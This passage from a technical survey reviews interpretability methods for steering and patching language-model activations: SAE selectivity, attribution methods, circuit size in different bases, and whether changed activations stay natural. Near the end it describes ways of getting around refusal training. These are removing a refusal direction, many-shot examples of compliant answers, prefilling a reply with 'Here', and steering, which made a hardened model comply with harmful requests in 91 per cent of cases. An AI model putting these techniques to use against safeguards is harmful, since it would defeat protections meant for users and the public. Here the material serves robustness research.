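|---|---|---|---|
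| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-*k* | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-*k* | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The means range from 0.25 to 0.84, so the changes to other concepts typically added up to more than the change to the target. But if the sums include all the values of the other concepts, a feature that moved every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14, so even the least selective SAEs changed the target about twice as much as the average non-target value.

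A higher correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective. Mean selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons. A contrast vector built from such data would instead become more contaminated. But only one pair of values was correlated, so an average over all features could hide a change in that pair. The sample texts may reflect such a change. When science and positive sentiment always occurred together in training, steering Gemma towards science after "Once upon a time" produced a "brave" little girl with a heart condition. When they were uncorrelated in training, the girl had a genetic disorder and the text did not call her brave.

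The gap between the two kinds of test makes sense because an SAE uses different vectors to read and write a feature. The encoder vector reads the feature from the activation, and tests of what the feature predicts depend on this reading. Steering adds the feature's decoder vector, which changes every concept whose readout in later layers overlaps with that vector. Steering with a feature that responds to a single concept can therefore change several.

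### Effects that add up but still overlap

Side effects could also arise if features interacted, for example if a later neuron responded only when two of them were strong. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once and comparing the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. They used coefficients from 0.1 to 5 and measured the effects on the science domain and positive sentiment. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE type, model and correlation they report.

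Additive effects are compatible with poor selectivity. In the earlier two-number example, the gradient step for A, (1, 0), changes B by 0.6, and the vector (0, 1.25) changes B by 1. Together they change B by 1.6, which is exactly the sum, but the step for A has still disturbed B. If later layers read B linearly, any two changes behave this way:

*w*(B) · (*δ*₁ + *δ*₂) = *w*(B) · *δ*₁ + *w*(B) · *δ*₂

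The equation holds whether or not *w*(B) · *δ*₁ is zero. The experiment therefore makes interactions an unlikely cause of the side effects, but it does not show that the features control separate concepts.

Additivity also suggests that a researcher who has measured the whole matrix *S* could combine features so that their unwanted effects cancel. In the example, subtracting 0.6 times (0, 1.25) from (1, 0) gives (1, −0.75), the vector that changes A alone. Concepts outside the matrix could still change.

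The selectivity scores come from strong steering, at five times the highest activation seen in training, and some of the spillover may come from that strength. The additivity result does not settle this, because it shows that the effects of different features add, not that each effect grows in proportion to *α*. If the effect on the target grew in proportion to *α* while side effects grew with its square, joint effects would still equal the sum of separate ones, but weaker steering would be more selective. Selectivity scores at smaller values of *α* would test this.

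The data is also much narrower than ordinary text. It consists of template sentences and covers only four concepts, all of them categories. This makes the labels reliable, but the scores are a poor guide to how often steering fails in practice. Mueller and colleagues present the study as a way to find out when and why steering fails, and leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often it fails.

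### Features that detect a concept and features that control it

Choosing the feature that correlates most with a concept favours features that detect it in the input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers should choose features by their effect on the output instead. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens it would promote most if its decoder vector went straight to the output matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how far the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens rises:

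Output score = *P*(after) − *P*(before), where *P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

This measures the effect of an actual intervention and needs no gradient.

The researchers scored 2,600 features in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. A layer 8 feature that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

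Arad and colleagues say that high values of both scores "rarely co-occur" but give examples of features with both, so Mueller and colleagues slightly overstate the separation when they describe detecting and controlling features as nearly disjoint. Steering with one feature that had both, whose top token was "contact", made the model repeat "lenses". Such features tended to produce words that often occur next to their top token instead of the token itself, so they may be less useful for steering.

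Features with higher output scores steered better, even within the later layers. On AxBench, which scores concept, relevance and fluency, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gains were about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold.

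These gains need some caution because AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filtered score covers only the concepts whose features steer well, while the scores for competing methods cover all concepts. Neither the output score nor AxBench measures whether other concepts changed.

Mueller and colleagues tested this for features chosen by their effect. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of a final-layer probe's logit with respect to that feature, then chose the feature with the highest average. Steering these features had much larger effects at similar coefficients, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower. Steering detectors instead of controllers therefore can't be the main reason for the side effects. Mueller and colleagues point out that ranking features by their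 effect does nothing to exclude unrelated concepts.

Using a single feature may also leave part of a concept unchanged. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions resemble a probe's direction often steer about equally well, probably because the SAE has split one concept into several features. Combining these features should change the concept more completely, but the effect on selectivity depends on whether their side effects cancel or add up.

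### Estimating the effect of each unit

Attribution patching, which the first section described for connections between components, also works for single neurons or features. It scores each unit by multiplying the difference in the unit's value *v* between the two inputs by the gradient of *M*, the model's preference between two answers, with respect to *v*. A unit therefore gets a large score only if its value differs between the inputs and influences the model's preference.

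Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from the slope at a single point. Suppose *M* = max(0, *v* − 1), with *v* = 0 on the original input and 3 on the source. The slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but the patch raises *M* by 2. Integrated gradients averages the slope between the two values. Here the slope is 0 for the first third of the interval and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. In practice, researchers sample a limited number of points, each with its own backward pass. Ten evenly spaced points that include the original value but not the source value give an estimate of 1.8.

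RelP, a newer method, needs only one backward pass. It holds the attention weights, the divisors used in normalisation and part of each MLP's activation function fixed at their values on the given input. This makes the network linear except where an MLP multiplies two signals, and there RelP halves the gradient. If an MLP multiplies 2*x* by 3*x*, then at *x* = 1 the output is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by *x* would count the output twice. Halving the gradient makes the scores add up to the output. However, RelP assigns a score of zero to a unit that affects the output only by changing the attention weights.

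Changing the basis changes how attribution patching divides an activation's total score among units, but not the total itself. In the two-number example, the activations of the clean pair differ by (1, −0.75). If *M* is the reading of A, its gradient is (1, 0), so the first coordinate scores 1 and the second scores 0, and a single unit seems to account for the whole effect. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees changes the scores to 0.125 and 0.875. The number of units a researcher needs to explain a behaviour therefore depends partly on the basis.

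The top few units by such a score would have a large combined effect even if each neuron's role were random, because some neurons would have large effects by chance and the ranking would put them at the top. Comparing them with randomly chosen neurons does not rule this out, because nobody selected those neurons for their effect. It would be more informative to compare them with the top-ranked units of another basis, or to test them on concepts not used in the ranking.

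### Neurons and dictionary features as parts of a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made the first of these comparisons. They looked for the smallest set of units that explains subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using four types of sentence. In one, the model has to write "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences per type, kept the *k* highest and tested this circuit on 40 further pairs. They used two measures:

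Faithfulness = (*M*(circuit only) − *M*(nothing)) / (*M*(full model) − *M*(nothing))

Completeness = (*M*(all but the circuit) − *M*(nothing)) / (*M*(full model) − *M*(nothing))

*M* is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. "Circuit only" means that every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and "nothing" means that every unit is. Suppose *M* is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing, 3.6 for the circuit only and 0.4 for everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. The best possible completeness here is 0, because removing a full circuit should leave none of the behaviour. Canby and colleagues use "completeness" in a different sense, in which the best value is 1.

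Earlier comparisons had used each MLP's output as the neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the actual neurons, the activations just after the MLP's nonlinear function. Circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. A fixed matrix turns the neuron activations into the MLP output, so the output contains no information that the neurons lack. The difference in size therefore comes from the choice of coordinates, which fits the claim that MLP neurons have a privileged basis and MLP outputs do not.

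Whether neuron circuits were as small as SAE feature circuits depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the results only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and not at all for those trained on the residual stream. With integrated gradients alone, the SAE basis would have appeared sparser.

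RelP is less clearly the better method in general. Arora and colleagues also tested it on circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs in the same model. Averaged over five tasks, RelP's error was 0.08, the same as for ordinary attribution patching of connections. The two variants of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

Faithfulness and completeness measure how much of the agreement behaviour the circuit carries, not what else its neurons do, so a small circuit is not necessarily selective. Some of the most important neurons respond to more than subject number. One is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names and negative for plural forms in other languages.

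A second experiment gives some evidence about side effects. The researchers used attribution to find 257 neurons involved in answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states, so the intervention changed the state while correctly preserving the type of answer. Because this is a single example with hand-picked neurons and a strength chosen separately for each group, it shows that groups of neurons can be selective but doesn't establish that they usually are.

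### Several bases under one selection rule

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows a fairer comparison because it selects the parts to patch in the same way for three of its bases: the activation's own coordinates, its principal components and its SAE features. For each of these, it trains a mask to select parts so that swapping them gives the expected answer. The fourth basis is a subspace that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directly from the same kind of data. The table gives the percentage of expected answers, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two targets come from four-option school science questions, and the third is the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

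| Basis | Answer letter: Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position: Gemma | Llama | Carried 1: Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 88 (94) | 88 (99) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Single coordinates | 82 (99) | 85 (100) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 84 (100) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
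| SAE features | 70 (89) | 74 (94) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

DAS is usually best on average, and SAE features are no better than single coordinates in most columns. But the basis matters less in the best layers. In those layers, masks over coordinates or principal components do at least as well as DAS for the answer letter, and DAS does worst for the carried 1 in Gemma.

In these tasks, the "neurons" in *MIB* are single coordinates of the residual stream, which has at most a weak preferred basis, whereas Arora and colleagues studied MLP neurons. A mask can also include many coordinates at once, so a high score doesn't mean that individual coordinates carry the concept. The two studies' rankings of neurons and SAE features therefore neither confirm nor contradict each other.

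The accuracy scores do catch some side effects, because some expected answers require the patch to leave another variable unchanged. Suppose the original question labels its options A to D, while the source question labels them W to Z and has its correct option in second place. If a patch transfers only the position, the model should answer "B", and if it transfers only the letter, the model should answer "X". A patch that transfers both cannot pass both tests. In the addition task, a patch that removes only the carried 1 from 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32, and the answer counts as wrong if the last digit changes too.

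These checks cover only variables that affect the same answer. A patch that changed the model's reading of the question's topic would not lower the score if the answer letter came out right. The RAVEL data, which *MIB* also uses, is better for finding such effects because it has questions about an entity's other attributes.

More flexible bases may do better than any in the table. *From Directions to Regions* tested its method, which uses the local geometry of activations, on a simpler multiple-choice task from the benchmark. The method beat SAEs by up to 15 points and nearly matched masks over single coordinates in Gemma. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. But their scores are harder to interpret, because a nonlinear method might build the variable instead of finding it in the network. Sun, Huang and colleagues raised this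 risk about their own flexible method.

The choice of attribution method also matters in *MIB*'s comparison of circuits. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, exact patching of each connection had an error of 0.02 in GPT-2, against 0.03 for the best approximations. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching had an error of 0.49, against 0.02 for a version of integrated gradients. The benchmark used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, but exact patching also measures each connection on its own, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. A more accurate score for each unit therefore does not guarantee a better choice of units.

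### Training a network to group its units

Researchers can also train a network so that related units form groups, instead of searching for a better basis after training. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) did this with Topo-Omni, a model that accepts video, sound and text. They assigned the units of an existing model to places on a two-dimensional sheet and trained it further, with an extra loss that makes neighbouring units respond similarly. Patches of units selective for faces, scenes, objects and written words emerged without any category labels in training.

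The researchers find a patch by contrast, much as in contrastive steering. For faces, they compare each unit's responses to videos of faces and videos of objects, and keep the units with the largest difference. This produced 339 units that, on average, responded more to faces than to any other category. They report that driving a patch selectively biases what the model perceives and that suppressing one selectively impairs it. If so, a contrast can identify units where intervening mostly affects one category.

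"Selective" can describe either a patch's responses or the effects of driving it. In neuroscience, a patch is selective if it responds more to one category than to others. The face patch had a score (*d′*) of 0.36, so its average response to faces was only about a third of a standard deviation higher. With this much overlap, the patch could still take part in recognising other categories. Response scores therefore can't show whether driving the patch selectively controls face perception. Researchers have to measure how much driving it also changes the perception of scenes or objects.

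The spatial layout did not make the units' responses more like those of the human brain, since a version trained without the spatial loss matched human response profiles about equally well. The main benefit for interventions may be practical, since a researcher can act on one compact patch instead of units scattered through the network. Researchers could test whether the layout also reduces side effects by running the same interventions on both versions.

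### Which results carry over to another basis

A concept that can be read separately cannot always be changed separately. This is the clearest result that holds in more than one basis. Mueller and colleagues found it for SAE features, and on RAVEL, attributes that linear probes read almost perfectly were often hard to change alone. The linear formula for side effects gives a reason to expect the same in any basis.

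Choosing units only by their effect on the target slightly lowered selectivity for the SAE features in the synthetic sentences. It also made steering less selective with Gu and colleagues' image dictionary. Both tests used dictionary features, so nobody has shown this for MLP neurons or learned subspaces.

Researchers have tested additivity only with SAE features. If the later layers are close to linear over the range of the interventions, additivity should also hold for steps along neurons or learned directions. A failure in another basis would reveal interactions that happened not to arise with the SAE features.

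The measured size of a circuit depends on the basis and the attribution method. About 200 of Llama's MLP neurons, as ranked by RelP, control agreement, but this doesn't mean that the mechanism for agreement has 200 parts. Comparisons between bases also depend on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, SAE features look sparser than neurons, but with RelP the two look equally sparse.

Mueller and colleagues steered only SAE features, so their selectivity scores can't be compared with scores for neurons or learned subspaces. A fair comparison would apply one selection rule to every basis, adjust the strength of each intervention until the target concept changes by the same amount, and then measure the effects on the same set of other concepts. RAVEL comes closest, but it used different selection rules for different bases and did not equalize the change in the target concept.

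## Checks on whether changed activations still look natural

Two interventions can change the target concept by the same amount, yet one may leave the network with an activation that no input produces. Suppose a layer's activation is a pair of numbers that are always nearly equal, such as (1, 1) for one input and (3, 3) for another. Patching only the first number of (3, 3) into (1, 1) gives (3, 1). Each number is normal on its own, but no input produces the two together, so later layers were never trained on this combination.

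Abnormal activations can undermine claims about selectivity. Later layers may react to the abnormality itself, and a researcher could mistake that reaction for an overlap between two concepts. Probes may also give inaccurate results on these activations, and Canby and colleagues could not rule out this risk with their validation probes.

### Measuring the distance to natural activations

If a natural activation is one that some input produces, almost every change makes an activation unnatural. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points, and a shifted activation will almost never exactly match one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this for steering with a difference of means in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. But their proof applies to tiny and large changes alike, so it doesn't show whether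 being unnatural in this sense matters. That depends partly on how close the changed activation is to natural ones, which they leave to later work.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a November 2025 study by Grant, Han and colleagues, measures this distance. It uses the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which pairs the activations in two sets so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible:

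EMD = min over all pairings of (1/*N*) Σ ‖*h* − *h′*(paired with *h*)‖

Suppose the natural values are 0 and 4 and the changed values are 1 and 6. The best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 4 with 6, so the earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average of 1 and 2, or 1.5. Even a perfect change from singular to plural would move activations, so the baseline has to allow for that movement. Grant and colleagues therefore also measure the distance from the original activations to natural activations that already have the intended value.

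One study tested three interventions on Llama models: adding a difference of means, reconstructing activations with an SAE, and patching a subspace learned with Boundless DAS. All three exceeded the baseline. The SAE test didn't change any features, so its result reflects only reconstruction error. The study didn't test gradient steps.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Let *v* be the part of a changed activation that departs from the natural range, and let *F* be the computation performed by the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues call *v* harmless if it lies in the "behavioral null-space", which means that

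*F*(*h* + *v*) = *F*(*h*) for every natural activation *h*

Adding a change *v* to the input of a single weight matrix *W* leaves the matrix's output the same if *Wv* = 0. Whether *v* is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because *v* could alter an intermediate layer without altering the network's final output. A probe for a non-target concept might also respond to *v*, indicating a side effect that makes no difference to the network.

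Harmful divergence takes two forms. In the first, the changed activation lies outside the set of natural activations with the target value and switches on a hidden pathway, such as a neuron that is silent for all of that set but now affects the output. The study constructs an example with three neurons, whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the two B activations turns both into A:

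| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the vector: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the vector: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

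The first B becomes A only through neuron 3, which responds to no natural activation. The second becomes A through neuron 1, which also responds to a natural A. A researcher who checked only the resulting class would count both as successes.

The second harmful form is a dormant change, where *F*(*h* + *v*) = *F*(*h*) holds in some contexts but not others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. Natural activations produce C only when the context number is at least 1, but after the intervention on the first B, any number above 0.75 is enough. Tests with context numbers up to 0.7 would miss this side effect, and ruling out side effects completely would require testing every possible context.

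### A loss that keeps patches closer to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains the patched subspace. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the combination of values the patch should produce. If *h*(CL) is this average, with CL standing for "counterfactual latent", the loss is

*L*(CL) = ½‖*h′* − *h*(CL)‖² − ½ cos(*h′*, *h*(CL))

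*L*(total) = *εL*(CL) + *L*(DAS)

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of the weight *ε* reduced the EMD without lowering the accuracy of the patches. The study also trained a small classifier on artificial data, with ten classes defined by two features. There it compared the usual DAS loss with a version of the new loss that applies only to the learned subspaces:

| Training loss | EMD along the two features | Interchange intervention accuracy |
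|---|---|---|
| DAS loss only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| CL loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The distance fell by 78 per cent and accuracy hardly changed. Subspaces trained with the new loss also worked better on classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, those with a lower EMD in training tended to have higher accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73), but the runs differed in their losses as well as their divergence.

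Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. An average can also be a poor target. In the three-neuron example, the average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no neuron and scores 0. A loss that pulled patches all the way to this point would undo the change to class A.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on natural activations and uses it to keep steered activations within the natural range. But moving an activation back into that range is also an intervention, so researchers would have to check that step for side effects.

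### How each family leaves the natural range

A whole-vector patch inserts a real activation, so any abnormality comes from its surroundings. If a researcher patches the activation at "Paris" with one from a run on "Tokyo", later positions can still draw on other parts of the original prompt that fit only Paris. This argument has not been tested by measurement, although there is a related proof. Mishra and colleagues prove that if a steering vector is chosen to make the activation at one position equal to another prompt's, and the researcher keeps adding that vector, the activation at the next position will almost surely not match the other prompt's. This proof also concerns only exact equality, so it does not show how far apart the activations are. A clash with the context could explain the RAVEL answers that matched neither entity after a whole-vector patch, but those answers do not establish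 that there was one.

A partial patch can combine two natural activations into an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate patches always stay inside a convex set only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex set, some pairs of inputs produce patches outside it, but the proof doesn't establish how many pairs do or how far outside the patches land. The EMD for Boundless DAS is a measurement of divergence under partial patching. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are also a form of divergence, since natural activations do not vary along a dormant direction.

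The evidence is most extensive for added vectors. Besides the EMD result, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering affected a property it did not target. In the paper's task, a model predicts numbers from a normal distribution. Steering from a mean of 300 towards 700 moved the predictions through a mean of 500, where their variance was abnormally large. The natural activations for different means lie on a curve, and the straight steering path left that curve.

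Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a similar problem with days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced activations with points on a straight line between the average activations for two days, or with points on a curve fitted through the averages for all seven. The output probabilities' total deviation from the model's natural ones was 0.93 along the line and 0.34 along the curve. Across four tasks, the line was worse by a factor of 2.8 on average. Both paths start and end at the same averages and differ only in between, so the result applies more to steering partway than to a step that reaches the target.

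A fixed vector can also be too long for some activations and too short for others. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese. On web text not used for tuning, the best fixed strength produced non-Chinese tokens 8.18 per cent of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each activation reduced this to 6.61 per cent, so a well-tuned fixed strength was nearly as good.

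The case that gradient steps make activations unnatural is mostly theoretical. A gradient doesn't measure how much each number in an activation naturally varies. Suppose a score rises equally fast with two numbers, but the first typically varies by 1 between inputs and the second by 0.1. A gradient step that raises both by 1 changes the first by a typical amount and the second by ten times its usual variation. The collapsed bird images in the experiments by Gu and colleagues fit this argument, but image error only indirectly measures whether activations are unnatural.

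By contrast, when Wurgaft and colleagues optimised activations to reproduce a natural sequence of outputs, the resulting paths followed the curve of natural activations better than straight lines did (for weekdays, an R² of 0.77 against 0.42). However, they confined the search to 32 principal components, where natural activations vary a lot, and they matched a whole natural output distribution instead of maximising a score. Both choices reduce the risk of producing unnatural activations, so the result does not show that unrestricted gradient steps keep activations natural.

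### Controls and what they rule out

Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector tests whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. If the steering vector changes the grammatical number of the nearer noun but random vectors don't, size alone is not the cause. But this test is easy to pass, because most random directions have little to do with how activations naturally vary. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) therefore adds random-difference directions and principal components as baselines. It also rotates activations instead of lengthening them, which rules out effects of length. None of these controls shows that the chosen direction leads to a natural activation.

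Measuring an activation's distance from real ones can rule out large departures, but the network can still process an activation abnormally even if it passes a statistical check. Finlayson and colleagues drew artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. In later layers, natural activations generally grew longer, while artificial ones often shrank. At the layer where this difference was most informative in each model, it alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

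Grant and colleagues propose a check that takes the network's response into account. The researcher finds the natural activations closest to the changed one and isolates the part of the change that does not match how they vary. If that part is harmless, adding it to natural activations should not change the output. The check can still miss dormant changes, which affect the output only in contexts outside the test.

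Varying the strength of an intervention shows whether a side effect already occurs with small changes, in which case extreme strength cannot be the whole explanation. A side effect that appears only at high strength may be a reaction to an abnormal activation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from the natural range and makes the output less reliable, which fits the loss of fluency under strong steering. But a sudden effect does not prove that an activation is abnormal. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations lie in separate basins, regions where later layers compress differences between nearby activations. Crossing from one basin to another can change the output abruptly even if both contain natural activations.

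The most informative control for selectivity is an input that naturally has the target value. After making "boy" plural in "the boy with the keys", a researcher can run "the boys with the keys" and compare the probe readings, word probabilities and active neurons. A neuron that is active only after the intervention suggests a hidden pathway, and this check would find neuron 3 in the earlier example. The comparison also shows which other changes normally accompany the target, such as a change of continent when the country changes. It can rule out abnormalities only in the quantities and contexts that the researcher compares.

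It may be hard to find an input that naturally produces the same activations as steering. Mishra and colleagues tried to match the effect of removing a refusal direction by showing a model up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that the two methods work differently inside the model, which may be right. But the distance alone is weak evidence, because dozens of examples also change much else in the activations.

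### When an unnatural activation is still informative

An experiment may need an unnatural activation to separate concepts that normally occur together. If the subject and the noun nearer the verb were always both singular or both plural, changing the number of only one would be unnatural, but it would be the way to find out which one the model uses. Grant and colleagues also say that divergence from natural activations does not make a method or its conclusions wrong, and that a researcher may want to change directions thought to have no effect on the network, to test whether that is true.

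An unnatural activation can also trigger a mechanism that the model uses on ordinary inputs. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards refusal at only the first token of its reply to "Why is the sky blue?". The model refused, and its activations at the following, unsteered tokens fell in the same basin as those of ordinary refusals. This is good evidence that the vector triggered the model's usual refusal mechanism. It is weaker evidence of selectivity, because an activation can return to a natural region even if its non-target concepts have changed.

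Other results show what a network can do, but not that it does so on ordinary prompts. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand attacks on its activations. Forcing its reply to start with "Here" never made it comply with harmful requests, although this worked at least 77 per cent of the time on six other models. Steering made it comply in 91 per cent of cases. This shows that the model could still comply, but isn't evidence that any prompt would make it do so. Similarly, a side effect that appears only under steering matters to anyone who steers the model, but it may not mean that the concepts overlap on ordinary inputs.
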